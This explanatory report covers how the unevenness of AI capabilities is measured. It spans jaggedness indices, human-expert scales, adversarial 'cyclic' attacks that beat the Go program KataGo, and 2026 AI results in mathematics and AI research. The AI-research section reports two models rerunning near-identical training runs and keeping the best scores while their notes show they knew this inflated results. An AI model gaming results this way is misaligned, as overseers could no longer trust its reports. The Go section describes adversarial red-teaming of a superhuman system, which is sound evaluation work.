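jaggedness index = √(average of (clipped score − the model's mean clipped score)²)

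The index is 0 for an even profile. It reaches the limit when a model scores +3 or better on half the tests and −3 or worse on the other half. With only two tests, the index is half the difference between the two scores.

The worked example compares two Google models on the AIME 2025 mathematics exam and the ARC-AGI-1 visual puzzles. The last row of the table adds a model that gets everything right.

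| | AIME 2025 (out of 15) | Rescaled | ARC-AGI-1 | Rescaled | Jaggedness index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.20 | 1.99 | 41% | −1.02 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.25 | 2.29 | 75% | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| Perfect scores | 15 | 2.50 | 100% | 1.57 | 0.47 |

Morris and colleagues conclude that Gemini's capabilities are becoming smoother, though they offer the numbers as an illustration of the method. Still, the improvement on the puzzles was real, since the older model did worse than the average person and the newer one did better.

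But most of the drop in the index was guaranteed once the puzzle score reached 75%, however much the model had improved at mathematics, because the mathematics exam has a maximum score of 15. Gemini 3 Pro gained 1.49 standard deviations on the puzzles. An equal gain in mathematics would have left it exactly as uneven as its predecessor, but it would have needed 18.4 points to show that gain. Even a perfect mathematics score would have lowered the index to about 1.01.

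### What happens at the ceiling

Any model that gets full marks on both tests has an index of 0.47, because the tests' maximum scores determine that number. A perfect AIME score is 2.5 standard deviations above the average for human experts, a perfect ARC-AGI-1 score is 1.57 above the average for ordinary people, and the index is half the difference. Two models could have very different abilities beyond what the tests measure and get the same index.

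Tests also lose precision well before anyone gets full marks. *a benchmark is a sensor* illustrates this with a toy version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. A score of 50% on the hardest part of FrontierMath puts a model at 161.6 on the index, give or take 0.75, while a score of 95% puts it at 176, give or take 4. The margin would be even wider for GPT-6 Astra's 98%.

Developers can write harder tests, but *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that AI progress makes benchmarks obsolete and that the human judgment needed to replace them is scarce. Even with harder tests, the jaggedness index can't measure unevenness beyond 3 standard deviations above people, because it clips scores at +3. A system that is 4 standard deviations above people at one task and 40 above them at another gets +3 for both, so it appears perfectly even.

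Clipping can also reverse a trend. Take three generations of an invented system whose abilities spread further and further apart:

| Generation | Rescaled scores on three tests | Spread without clipping | Index with a limit of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1, 2, 3 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Second | 2, 4, 6 | 1.63 | 0.47 |
| Third | 3, 6, 9 | 2.45 | 0 |

The true spread triples while the index falls to zero. Every system that beats people by at least three standard deviations on everything will have an index of zero, so a researcher who used the index to test whether abilities converge above human level would always find that they do.

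Morris and colleagues admit that the upper limit is somewhat arbitrary. They suggest tying it to a human percentile, such as the 99th (2.3 standard deviations above the mean on a bell curve) or the 99.9th (3.1). This would make the limit easier to interpret but would not solve the problem.

They have a good reason to clip, though. Suppose a model scores +2 on nine tests and +40 on a tenth. Without clipping, the index is 11.4, nearly all of it due to the one test. With clipping, it is 0.3, and the model looks almost smooth. Morris and colleagues also mention the median absolute deviation, a measure of spread that ignores outliers, but it would be zero for this profile. And if no human can do a task, every person scores zero, so the human standard deviation is zero and the rescaled score is infinite.

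For someone worried about dangerous capabilities, the single +40 is the most important fact about the model. A single index can be dominated by it or barely reflect it. The full profile shows it directly, so an evaluator should look at the profile and treat the index as a rough summary, useful mainly while a model is still within the human range on most tests.

### Putting people on the models' scale

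A different approach is to treat groups of people as if they were models. Epoch AI's index places models on a scale by their benchmark scores, but Epoch AI notes that a value on its own is an abstract number. In March 2026, the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* added human scores to the same calculation to see which models performed at the level of groups such as PhD-level specialists.

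With all the benchmarks included, average humans were rated more capable than experts because the two groups had mostly taken different tests. Ordinary people had mostly taken common-sense tests, which are easy for humans but were hard for AI, and the calculation rates tests as difficult when models do badly on them. Experts had mostly taken hard science exams and lost points there. When the Lab filled in some of the missing scores by assuming that experts would get 100% on tests that ordinary people get almost perfect scores on, most of the expert groups moved back above the average human.

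The Lab's main analysis dropped eight of the 38 benchmarks, all of them designed to be easy for people. The human groups then scored in the expected order. Average humans were at 0.55, skilled generalists (educated people working outside their field) at 1.54, domain experts at 2.54 and top performers at 4.53, with GPT-5 at 2.81. But the Lab got this result by removing the tests on which the models' pattern of strengths differs most from the human one, which took out much of the jaggedness before the scale was built.

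### Four skills instead of one

The Lab's four-skill index, from September 2026, puts the human-friendly tests back in. Each test-taker, whether a model or a group of people, has four abilities. Each benchmark has four weights, none of them negative, for how much it draws on each ability:

expected score = guessing score + (1 − guessing score) × S(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃ + w₄a₄ − difficulty)

Here a₁ to a₄ are the test-taker's abilities, w₁ to w₄ are the benchmark's weights, and S is the same S-shaped curve that Ho and colleagues use for a single ability. The guessing score on a four-option multiple-choice test is 25%. A test-taker whose weighted abilities exactly equal the difficulty scores 62.5%, halfway between the guessing score and full marks.

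A computer estimates all the abilities, weights and difficulties together. The Lab then named the four abilities after the benchmarks that depend on them most. One of them, Legacy QA, mainly reflects older question-answering tests. Nobody has run the tests that define it most clearly on recent frontier models, so the Lab made no forecasts for it. The table shows the other three.

| Skill | Benchmarks that define it | Best models, end of August 2026 | Forecast |
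|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | WMDP chemistry and biology, GPQA, FrontierMath | Above all nine human groups | Already passed |
| Agentic capabilities (carrying out long tasks) | GBAEval, Remote Labor Index, SWE-Bench Pro | Reaching skilled generalists | Past committees of domain experts by mid-2027 |
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2, VPCT | Above average humans, near skilled generalists, below experts | Domain experts by spring 2027, top performers by mid-2028 |

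If the forecasts come true, the best models will outperform every group of people on all three skills by 2028. Many people would call this the end of jaggedness, because even the models' weakest skills would be above human level.

The first row is a reason for caution. On WMDP chemistry, a multiple-choice test of knowledge relevant to weapons, the best model scored 80.9% and PhD-level chemists scored 43.3%. But every model since 2023 is above every human group on this scale, and nobody thinks the language models of 2023 were better scientists than all human scientists. The Lab's explanation is that these tests reward breadth of recall. A model has read about every area of chemistry, including those outside a given chemist's specialty.

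#### How much the human levels rest on

The Lab's short published list of human scores has only two from top performers: the best rater's 94.4% on BIG-Bench Hard, a mixed set of reasoning tasks, and a top player's 90% on GeoBench, which tests whether someone can tell where a photograph was taken. So the forecast that models will overtake top performers at fluid intelligence in mid-2028 depends on a human level that nobody has measured with the abstract puzzles that define the skill.

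The domain experts also have no scores on ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2 or VPCT. The list has no human scores on the three benchmarks that define the scale for agentic capabilities, so the Lab had to place people on that scale using other tests, such as OSWorld, on which students used unfamiliar software.

Some of the groups consist of one person. On the hardest level of the MATH benchmark, the skilled generalist is a computer science PhD student who didn't especially like mathematics and scored 40%. A three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad scored 90% on the same test. That score represents top performers in the March version but domain experts in the September version.

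The Lab makes up for missing data with assumptions. It requires a domain expert to be at least as good as a skilled generalist at every skill, and a committee to be at least as good as one of its members. These requirements are sensible, but they don't determine how much better the expert or the committee is, and the forecast dates depend on that. The Lab also assumes that models probably improve within a family, with a larger expected gain after a longer wait. The data can overrule this assumption, but where data are sparse, part of the upward trend in the forecasts comes from the assumption itself. Data are sparse nearly everywhere, since only 6% of the possible scores exist and the average test-taker has about six.

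#### Two answers that fit equally well

The Lab ran the estimation ten times. Six runs gave the results in the table. The other four produced the same four skills, but their estimates for the human groups were on average 2.71 units lower for agentic capabilities and 0.71 units higher for fluid intelligence. For comparison, the Lab used a model in its forecasts only if the uncertainty in the model's ability was below about 0.33 units, with some exceptions for major new releases.

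In those four runs, models will soon pass every human group at agentic work but are still worse than the average person at fluid reasoning. Both solutions fit the known scores equally well and agree on how the best models compare with one another. But they disagree about where people fall on the scales, which we need to know to measure jaggedness.

Google's *Measuring progress toward AGI* proposes giving a broad set of cognitive tests to a demographically representative sample of adults, then placing each AI system within the human distribution for each ability. The human data would replace many guesses with measurements, but mostly near the middle of the distribution, because a representative sample includes very few exceptionally able people.

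#### Can one strength make up for a weakness?

The formula adds the weighted abilities, so a very high value for one can make up for a low value for another. This is a reasonable simplification within the range of the data. The Lab also tried a version in which a benchmark requires all of its skills at once, but the estimation never converged. An intermediate version worked only under heavy constraints and made worse predictions.

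Adding abilities together becomes less plausible far above human level. If a benchmark depends on both knowledge and agentic skill, the formula implies that enough knowledge alone will eventually produce a near-perfect score. But a system that knows everything about chemistry and loses track of what it is doing after ten minutes will not finish a week-long project. The formula would overestimate the most uneven systems most, and the error would grow as their strengths increased.

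### Does "how far above human" have a unit?

Even if researchers solved all of these problems and had excellent human data and tests with no ceiling, they would still need a unit that means the same thing at every point on the scale and for every ability. Without one, they could not compare, for example, a system's lead over people in mathematics with its lead in biology, so they could not tell whether abilities were spreading apart or drawing together.

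*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that AI research has no good unit for measuring capability. Someone who scores 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test isn't 50% better at mathematics than a friend who scores 4. We can usually trust the order of the scores, but not the size of the gap between them.

One of the essay's examples is the time horizon, a measure from the evaluation organisation METR. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take to do it, that the model completes about half the time. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719. If each minute represented the same amount of capability, that update would be a larger advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5. The essay suggests counting doublings instead, because the time people need rises exponentially as tasks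 get harder for them. The update was about 1.3 doublings, which seems much more ordinary.

The choice of scale can decide whether a system counts as becoming more uneven, even when everyone agrees on the facts. For example, one model might complete 3-hour programming tasks and 1-hour research tasks, while its successor manages 5 hours and 2 hours. The gap has grown from 2 hours to 3, but the ratio has shrunk from 3 to 2.5, so the two abilities have moved closer together on a scale of doublings.

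The statistical models also involve a choice of this kind, between an S-shaped curve and a straight line. With the S-shaped curve, going from 88% to 98% on a benchmark counts as nearly twice as much progress as going from 27% to 50%. With the straight line, it counts as less than half as much. According to the essay, the two shapes fit the Epoch index's benchmark data about equally well. They differ most near the top of a test's range, where the strongest models score.

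#### Rarity among people

Human standard deviations are a poor unit at great heights because there are no people there. Rarity has the same problem, but it is at least easy to understand. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, define a task's level by the share of the world's population that would succeed at it:

level = −log_B(share of people who succeed)

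If the base B is 10, one person in ten succeeds at level 1 and one in a hundred at level 2. Romero and colleagues wanted to know whether the levels on the 18 rating scales that Zhou and colleagues described went up in steps of this size. They took human results from school tests and reasoning tests and had language models estimate how the whole world would have done.

The steps differed greatly in size. The best-fitting base was about 32 for volume (how much material a task involves), 5 for knowledge and close to 1 for comprehension. About one person in a million could therefore do a task four levels up in volume, compared with about one in 700 for knowledge. A system rated at level 4 on both scales would look even, although its ability to handle volume would be far rarer among people than its knowledge.

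The bases are unreliable. Where Romero and colleagues could check the language models' estimates, the errors were only 3 or 4 percentage points on one set of reasoning tests, but 12 to 16 on an international school test. Even with perfect estimates, the scale could not distinguish between tasks that no living person can do. With a base of 10, a task that only one person in eight billion can do is just below level 10, and every task that nobody can do has an infinite level, whether it is slightly or vastly beyond the best human.

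#### Winning odds and bits

Some narrow abilities can be measured in real units above human level. In a game such as chess, strength can be defined as the odds of winning, so that a player with twice the strength has twice the odds against any given opponent. Chess programs have kept improving by this measure long after people could no longer beat them.

Even in chess, the unit may not capture what we mean by being good at the game. A program that would win a thousand games against a grandmaster for each one it lost has odds of 1,000 to 1, but few people would call it a thousand times better. According to the essay, programs almost always beat people less because they play brilliant moves than because they never make a clear mistake. When programs play each other, they draw so often that tournaments start them from unbalanced positions.

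Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, offers a unit that doesn't involve people or opponents. His test shows a model the start of a sequence, such as the countries around the Mediterranean clockwise from Italy, and asks for the next five terms. A small language model acts as a reference machine, and the difficulty of an item depends on how much help that machine needs:

difficulty in bits = bits needed to state the cheapest hint that works + log₂(tokens the machine processes)

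A token is a word or part of a word. The less predictable a hint's wording is, the more bits it takes. Each extra bit doubles the work in a systematic search for the answer, so 10 more bits at any point on the scale mean about 1,000 times as much searching.

The examiner can be much weaker than the model it tests, because it starts with a rule and generates the sequence, which is far easier than finding the rule from the sequence. Hernández-Orallo used a main reference machine with only 14 billion parameters to certify 51 of 151 candidate items, after removing those that were inconsistent or had a rival continuation. Across twelve models, the correlation between difficulty in bits and success was −0.79. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, had about an even chance of solving items at 160 bits, and the hardest item was at 380, so the scale extends far enough to measure much stronger systems.

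However, the test has few items near the top, and the number of bits depends on the reference machine. With the 14-billion-parameter machine, GPT-5.6 Sol's estimated success rate fell to one in three at 190 bits. With a smaller machine from the same family, it fell to that rate at 283 bits, far beyond the hardest item that the smaller machine could certify. The test also covers only sequences. Bits of sequence difficulty can't be converted into odds at chess or hours of programming, so even a good unit for each ability isn't enough to compare leads across abilities.

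### Trends that don't depend on the unit

Some statements about unevenness are true whatever units we use to measure capabilities. A model that beats experts at chemistry questions but loses to the average person at picture puzzles is uneven, and stretching or squeezing either scale can't change that. The comparison works because scores from the same people, or at least the same kinds of people, can serve as reference points on both scales.

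The date on which a model passed a human group doesn't depend on the units either, but a forecast of such a date does. The Lab makes its forecasts by extending the recent trend in a straight line, and a line that is straight in one unit is curved in another.

There are no shared markers for comparing abilities above the level of the best human performers. If a system outdoes everyone at both mathematics and biology, we can say which lead is larger only after choosing a purpose, such as money earned or years of research saved. Different purposes can give different trends, so a claim that abilities converge or diverge above human level is incomplete without a stated purpose.

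Morris and colleagues expect jaggedness to last, but they also consider that it might be temporary, because a sufficiently advanced system could direct its own learning and remove its relative weaknesses. Researchers can test part of this by checking whether any weaknesses relative to people remain. A system with none left could still be slightly superhuman at one thing and vastly superhuman at another. It would have little reason to close that gap unless the weaker ability was limiting what it could do.

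The simplest evidence about superhuman systems is probably also the most informative. If a system is far better than any person at some task and people can still find a way to beat it, its abilities are uneven whatever unit we measure them in.

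## Go programs that beat champions and lose to simple strategies

Go programs have been better than any human player for years, so we can use them to study the weaknesses of superhuman AI directly. In March 2016, AlphaGo, built by Google-owned DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, then one of the top professionals, by four games to one (Dean, *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*, 2026). Later programs are even stronger, but researchers have trained an opponent that beat one of the best of them in nearly every game, even though that opponent loses to amateurs.

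In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a grid, usually 19 by 19. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying all of its liberties, the empty points next to it. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins, so losing one very large group often means losing the game.

### How KataGo chooses a move

KataGo is an open-source program that learned Go by playing tens of millions of games against itself. Its neural network takes a position and produces a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of the chance of winning.

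KataGo then searches ahead, adding one future position at a time to a tree of possible continuations. Each addition is called a visit. To decide which continuation to explore, it repeatedly follows the move with the highest priority:

priority = average estimated value so far + α × network's probability for the move × √(visits to all moves from this position) ÷ (1 + visits to this move)

The first term favours moves that have turned out well so far. The second favours moves that the network rates as likely but the search has rarely tried. The constant α sets the weight of the second term. Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 0.5 and the search has made 100 visits from the position. The second term is 5α if none of those visits went to the move, and 0.1α if 49 of them did. When the search ends, KataGo usually plays the move with the most visits.

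Searching corrects many of the network's mistakes, because a bad move often looks bad a few turns later. But the network also evaluates those later positions. If it wrongly rates a group as safe until just before the group is captured, the search has to look ahead almost to the capture to find the problem.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) estimates that, without search, the strongest KataGo network of the time played at the level of a weak professional. With search at 512 visits per move, its estimated rating was about 4,500, when the best human was rated 3,845. If the rating scale is accurate at that level, the best human would win about one game in 44 against it.

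### An opponent trained to beat one program

Wang and colleagues trained an opponent solely to beat KataGo. They started with a small network with random settings and had it play about a million games against frozen copies of KataGo. It learned only from its own moves, so that it would exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers began with early, weak versions of KataGo and switched to a stronger version, or gave KataGo more search, whenever the opponent won often enough. The training took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

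An earlier opponent got KataGo to pass too soon, which ended the game while KataGo was behind under the rules used for computer Go. This worked only when KataGo did little or no searching. The researchers blocked the tactic with a simple rule about passing and trained a new opponent, which found a more serious weakness.

The new opponent won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which KataGo plays far better than the best humans. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used 10 million visits per move, which would take a high-end home computer over an hour.

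The opponent that beats KataGo is nevertheless a poor Go player. A novice on the research team beat it, and it ranked around 17 kyu, which is beginner level, after more than 2,300 games on a public Go server. So amateurs beat the opponent, the opponent beats KataGo, and KataGo beats amateurs. Giving each player a single number for strength can't describe all three results, because each player would need a higher number than the one it beats. The odds of winning are therefore a good unit for strength only if the pool of players includes no player like this one.

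### A ring of stones

The opponent wins with what researchers call a cyclic attack. It places a small group that looks lost and lets KataGo surround it, so that KataGo's stones form a ring. It then slowly surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. In the game Wang and colleagues describe in most detail, this took more than 100 moves. For most of that time, KataGo could have saved the ring with moves that even someone who had played for a few months might find. KataGo typically rates its chance of winning at over 99% until shortly before the capture, often until one move before.

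KataGo's developer, David Wu, suggests that the network counts a group's liberties by passing information from stone to stone. In a ring of stones, that information may keep circulating, which would make the network count the same liberties several times and rate the group as very safe. This hypothesis is consistent with the network's overconfidence. Rings are also rare in normal play, so few appeared in the games KataGo played against itself.

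More search helps up to a point. In ten positions where KataGo had made the losing mistake with 1,600 visits, it found a correct move in eight of them with 500,000 visits. But in five positions from games it lost with a million visits, it still chose a losing move with a billion. The opponent had also adapted. When KataGo had 10 million visits, its decisive mistake came about eight moves before the capture, compared with six at the lower search level, so the danger was harder to see in advance.

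People can use the strategy too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned it by studying the opponent's games and then played without a computer's help. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against a version of KataGo, the strongest program then on the server, and also won after giving it a nine-stone head start. A professional with nine extra stones would beat practically anyone, human or machine. Pelrine also beat Leela Zero, another superhuman program, and other players have since used the attack against several more.

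### Three defences

An amateur can stop the attack by capturing the small group inside the ring in time, so it seems that a superhuman program could learn to do the same. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, each time training new opponents against the defended program.

The first was KataGo's own. Beginning in December 2022, Wu had a small fraction of its training games, at first 0.08%, start from positions with such rings. By May 2023, the original opponent won none of 400 games against KataGo at 1,600 visits. But after further training, the opponent won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

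For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds in which KataGo learned to beat the latest opponent and the opponent then learned to beat the new KataGo. For the third, they trained a new program with a vision transformer instead of the convolutional network that KataGo uses. A convolutional network starts by processing small neighbourhoods of the board and then combines the results, which might explain why KataGo misjudges large rings, whereas a vision transformer can relate distant parts of the board directly.

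| Defended program | New opponent's strategy | Program's visits per move | Opponent's win rate | Opponent's training, as a share of the program's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
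| After nine rounds | Cyclic, last of the series | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| After nine rounds | Cyclic, trained separately | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

*Beyond the Board* (2024) describes a "gift" strategy in which KataGo gives away two stones and then can't recapture, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier board position. Nearly all the other successful strategies were new forms of the cyclic attack. To a person, these forms differ only slightly and are about equally easy to defend against.

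The defences did make attacks harder. The separately trained opponent in the table won only 4% of its games when the defended KataGo had 4,096 visits. But the nine rounds also made KataGo weaker in ordinary games, where the undefended version from 2022 beat it 66% of the time.

The transformer result is weaker evidence than the 78% suggests. The opponent used more than four times as much computation as the program it attacked, and the research team's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, rates that program as just short of superhuman at half as many visits. The result does show that a ring of stones can fool a strong program that has no convolutional network. Tseng and colleagues now suspect that self-play causes the weakness, since a program that plays only against copies of itself may never see the positions it misjudges.

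### Where things stand in 2026

The newest KataGo network in published tests of this kind dates from May 2024, so it is unclear how well current versions would do. Researchers still treat the problem as open. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) calls KataGo state-of-the-art and lists these attacks among the known imperfections of programs trained by self-play.

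In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo by two games to one. He began each game with a two-stone advantage, worth about 17 points according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). He had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and couldn't compute during his turns. 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) reports that he won the deciding game by avoiding fights and protecting his lead. The match is evidence about KataGo's ordinary strength rather than its weakness to simple strategies, and it suggests that the best human still needs a head start.

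In August, Ke Jie, who lost 3–0 to AlphaGo in 2017, said in a livestream that people can now beat the best programs by "playing dumb", even after giving them nine stones. 三言财经's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026) reports the remark, which sounds like a description of the cyclic attack, but includes no test of it. "Playing dumb" is bad advice if taken literally, since Wang and colleagues tried several crude strategies, including random moves and random moves near the edge, and none worked well once KataGo had at least four visits per move.

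### Average strength and worst-case strength

A program's average-case ability is how well it plays against the opponents it normally meets, and its worst-case ability is how well it plays against whichever opponent does best against it. KataGo's average-case ability is far above human level, but at least in the versions tested, its worst-case ability was below an amateur's in some positions.

Tseng and colleagues call a system human-robust if there is no point at which a person of ordinary skill could take over and, without hindsight, consistently do substantially better. An amateur who took over from KataGo at the right moment would stop these attacks practically every time. None of the tested programs is therefore human-robust, and their capabilities are uneven even within the single domain of Go.

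It is harder to say that KataGo is more uneven than a human champion, because nobody can freeze a champion and play a million games against the copy with access to its judgment of every position. Such a search might find strange weaknesses in people too. People also learn during a match. A champion who lost one ring of stones would presumably watch for the next, while the frozen KataGo kept making the same mistake.

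The evidence is mixed on whether such weaknesses shrink as a program improves. An older KataGo without search lost every game to an opponent playing random moves, mostly because it passed too early. The 2022 version was much harder to beat that way. But the cyclic opponent did worse against a very early KataGo than against later ones. Judging from the games, the early version played many unnecessary defensive moves, as human beginners do, and some of them happened to save its stones even though it hadn't detected the trap.

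Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. KataGo learned from one kind of game against one kind of opponent, while a language model learns from the writing of millions of people and could read a description of the trick. Tseng and colleagues argue that a robust Go program should be easy to build, because the rules are fixed, an attacker can only make legal moves, and the programs are already far better than people. If defences fail in Go, they will probably be harder to build for systems that must handle any request. Both arguments are reasonable, but results from a board game can't show how many such weaknesses a general system would have.

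### What a test of typical cases can miss

Suppose a system fails in one situation out of 10,000. A test of 1,000 randomly chosen situations has about a 90% chance of finding no failures, and the tester would need about 30,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing one. If all failures are equally harmful and nobody is trying to cause them, missing this one may not matter much. But an attacker who finds the situation can produce it every time, which raises the failure rate from 0.01% to nearly 100%.

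The Go program KataGo had been public since 2019, and many professionals and enthusiasts used it, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness before they trained an opponent to look for weaknesses. A high average score on typical cases is therefore poor evidence that a safeguard will hold against someone trying to break it. A low average score on a dangerous task is also poor evidence that a model can't do the task, since a determined user may find the one approach that works.

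Repeating old attacks isn't enough either. An evaluator who tested KataGo in May 2023 against only the original opponent would have concluded that it was fixed, but further training of that opponent soon showed otherwise. Evaluators have to search for new attacks after every fix and report how much effort they put in, because "we found no failure" means little without that information. In the nine-round experiment, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them, which is somewhat encouraging for defenders. Tseng and colleagues think a program might become fully robust if it could train against enough different attacks, but this would require a way to find them with much less computation.

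## Mathematics and AI research in 2026: one strong skill beside a weaker one

KataGo learned only Go, so all its weak spots are within Go. A language model learns many skills in the same training, and getting better at one may or may not help with the others. Mathematics and AI research are a good pair of skills for studying this. In the autumn of 2026, AI systems proved some of the most famous conjectures in mathematics, but two leading models failed to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published.

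### What AI and people did in mathematics

The Riemann hypothesis, posed in 1859, says that the points where the Riemann zeta function equals zero all lie on one line, apart from some that mathematicians understand well. This implies a lot about how often prime numbers occur. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument.

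The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof a day later. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two separate tools had confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several independently written checkers had accepted it.

Alpöge contributed a good deal. In his own account, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes at length, he had the idea of combining two techniques that worked in a simplified setting, and he picked the setting in which to try them on the real problem. From there, he writes, Claude "far outpaced me". Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, passes on *Quanta Magazine*'s description of months of repeated work guided by an expert. By contrast, most of the 377 results that OpenAI released in October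 came from a single prompt. (Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, counts 706 results.)

An expert isn't always necessary, either. In August, an Anthropic employee with no mathematical training asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis and left every mathematical choice to the model. It proved that more than 66% of the zeta function's nontrivial zeros lie on the critical line, up from a previous best of about 42%. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) reports that the model generated over 600 initial ideas and coordinated about sixty copies of itself. Mathematicians then condensed the argument and looked for gaps.

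The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture needed less human help than the full Riemann proof. It is about whether a quantum computer can answer a yes-or-no question about a long random string of bits while reading exponentially fewer of them than an ordinary computer. The quantum computer's probability of answering yes is a polynomial in the bits. The conjecture says that unless such a polynomial is nearly constant, at least one bit has a substantial influence on it:

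influence of a bit = average of (change in the polynomial when that bit is flipped)²

PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) gives the example 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃. Flipping x₄ always changes the value by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. Flipping x₁ changes the value by 0.2, but only when x₂ is 1, so its influence is 0.02. An ordinary computer can read the most influential bit first, then the most influential remaining bit, and so on until the rest hardly matter. It can then estimate the quantum computer's answer. If there is always an influential bit to read next, this doesn't take many steps, so the quantum computer's advantage can't be exponential for most strings.

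The startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) ran its own research software on a non-public Anthropic model and had a complete proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture on the third day. The proof passed Lean's checks. It builds on earlier ideas from several mathematicians, and four researchers had settled a special case in August. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, says he doesn't know how much of the credit belongs to PSI's software and how much to the model. He also thinks people would very likely have proved the conjecture, given some more years.

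Aaronson's *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) describes a further result, OpenAI's late-November proof that the number of steps needed to multiply two large n × n matrices grows as n to the power 9/4. Aaronson had never expected that proving the power is greater than 2 would be much easier than settling P versus NP, the most famous open problem in computer science.

AI has been less impressive at making its largest proof understandable. Rubinstein (2026) wrote a 265-page guide to the proof, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, with the help of three AI systems. The guide's second version, two days after the announcement, still relied on thirteen statements that it didn't prove. That is fast by human standards, but making sure the proof was right took only a day.

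### What AI did in AI research

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the clearest test of AI research. Epoch AI gave 3,000 hours of computing on AI chips to each of two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The models had to invent a new way to train a language model further, and it had to beat a strong existing method. Epoch AI compared their results to those of SDPO, a technique in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. SDPO was published too recently for either model to have seen it, and neither had internet access.

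On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement. But its method made training much slower, and at equal training time the figure was 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's technique brought no real improvement.

Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the good scores, although their own notes show they knew this would inflate their results. This works because training results are partly random. Even if a method has no effect, the best of 20 runs will on average score almost 1.9 standard deviations above the method's true mean.

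Newer models did better, but they had probably learned about SDPO in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO without mentioning it. Claude Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild it but gave up after several failed experiments. Owen and Bye conclude that carrying out an idea is still a bottleneck. This is probably the most informative part of the study, because a model that knows about SDPO but can't make it work lacks a practical skill, while failing to think of SDPO may just be bad luck.

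In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues tested less structured research. They gave agents (models that use tools and work through long tasks on their own) the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' authors rejected both results. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* contrasts this with the many earlier tests in which agents made progress because success was easy to verify. Two papers are a small sample, and the judges compared the agents' answers to their own work. Still, Epoch AI found a similar pattern of good engineering and weak research.

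#### Faster research with an incomplete researcher

Despite these failures, there is evidence that AI is speeding up AI research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a November report by METR on Anthropic. METR estimates that capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before (interval roughly 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI probably caused most of the speed-up. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but didn't take part in the study, reads the report in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* as showing that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration.

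But AI research isn't one skill. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* divides it into more than sixty tasks, and an AI system can save a lot of time without being able to do all of them:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (share of the work AI doesn't help with + share it does help with ÷ how much faster it makes that share)

If AI did half the work instantly and was useless for the other half, research would go twice as fast. Real projects are more complicated, but the formula shows that AI could double the speed of research despite a serious weakness. Research could not go more than twice as fast until AI learned to do some of the other half, no matter how good it became at the first.

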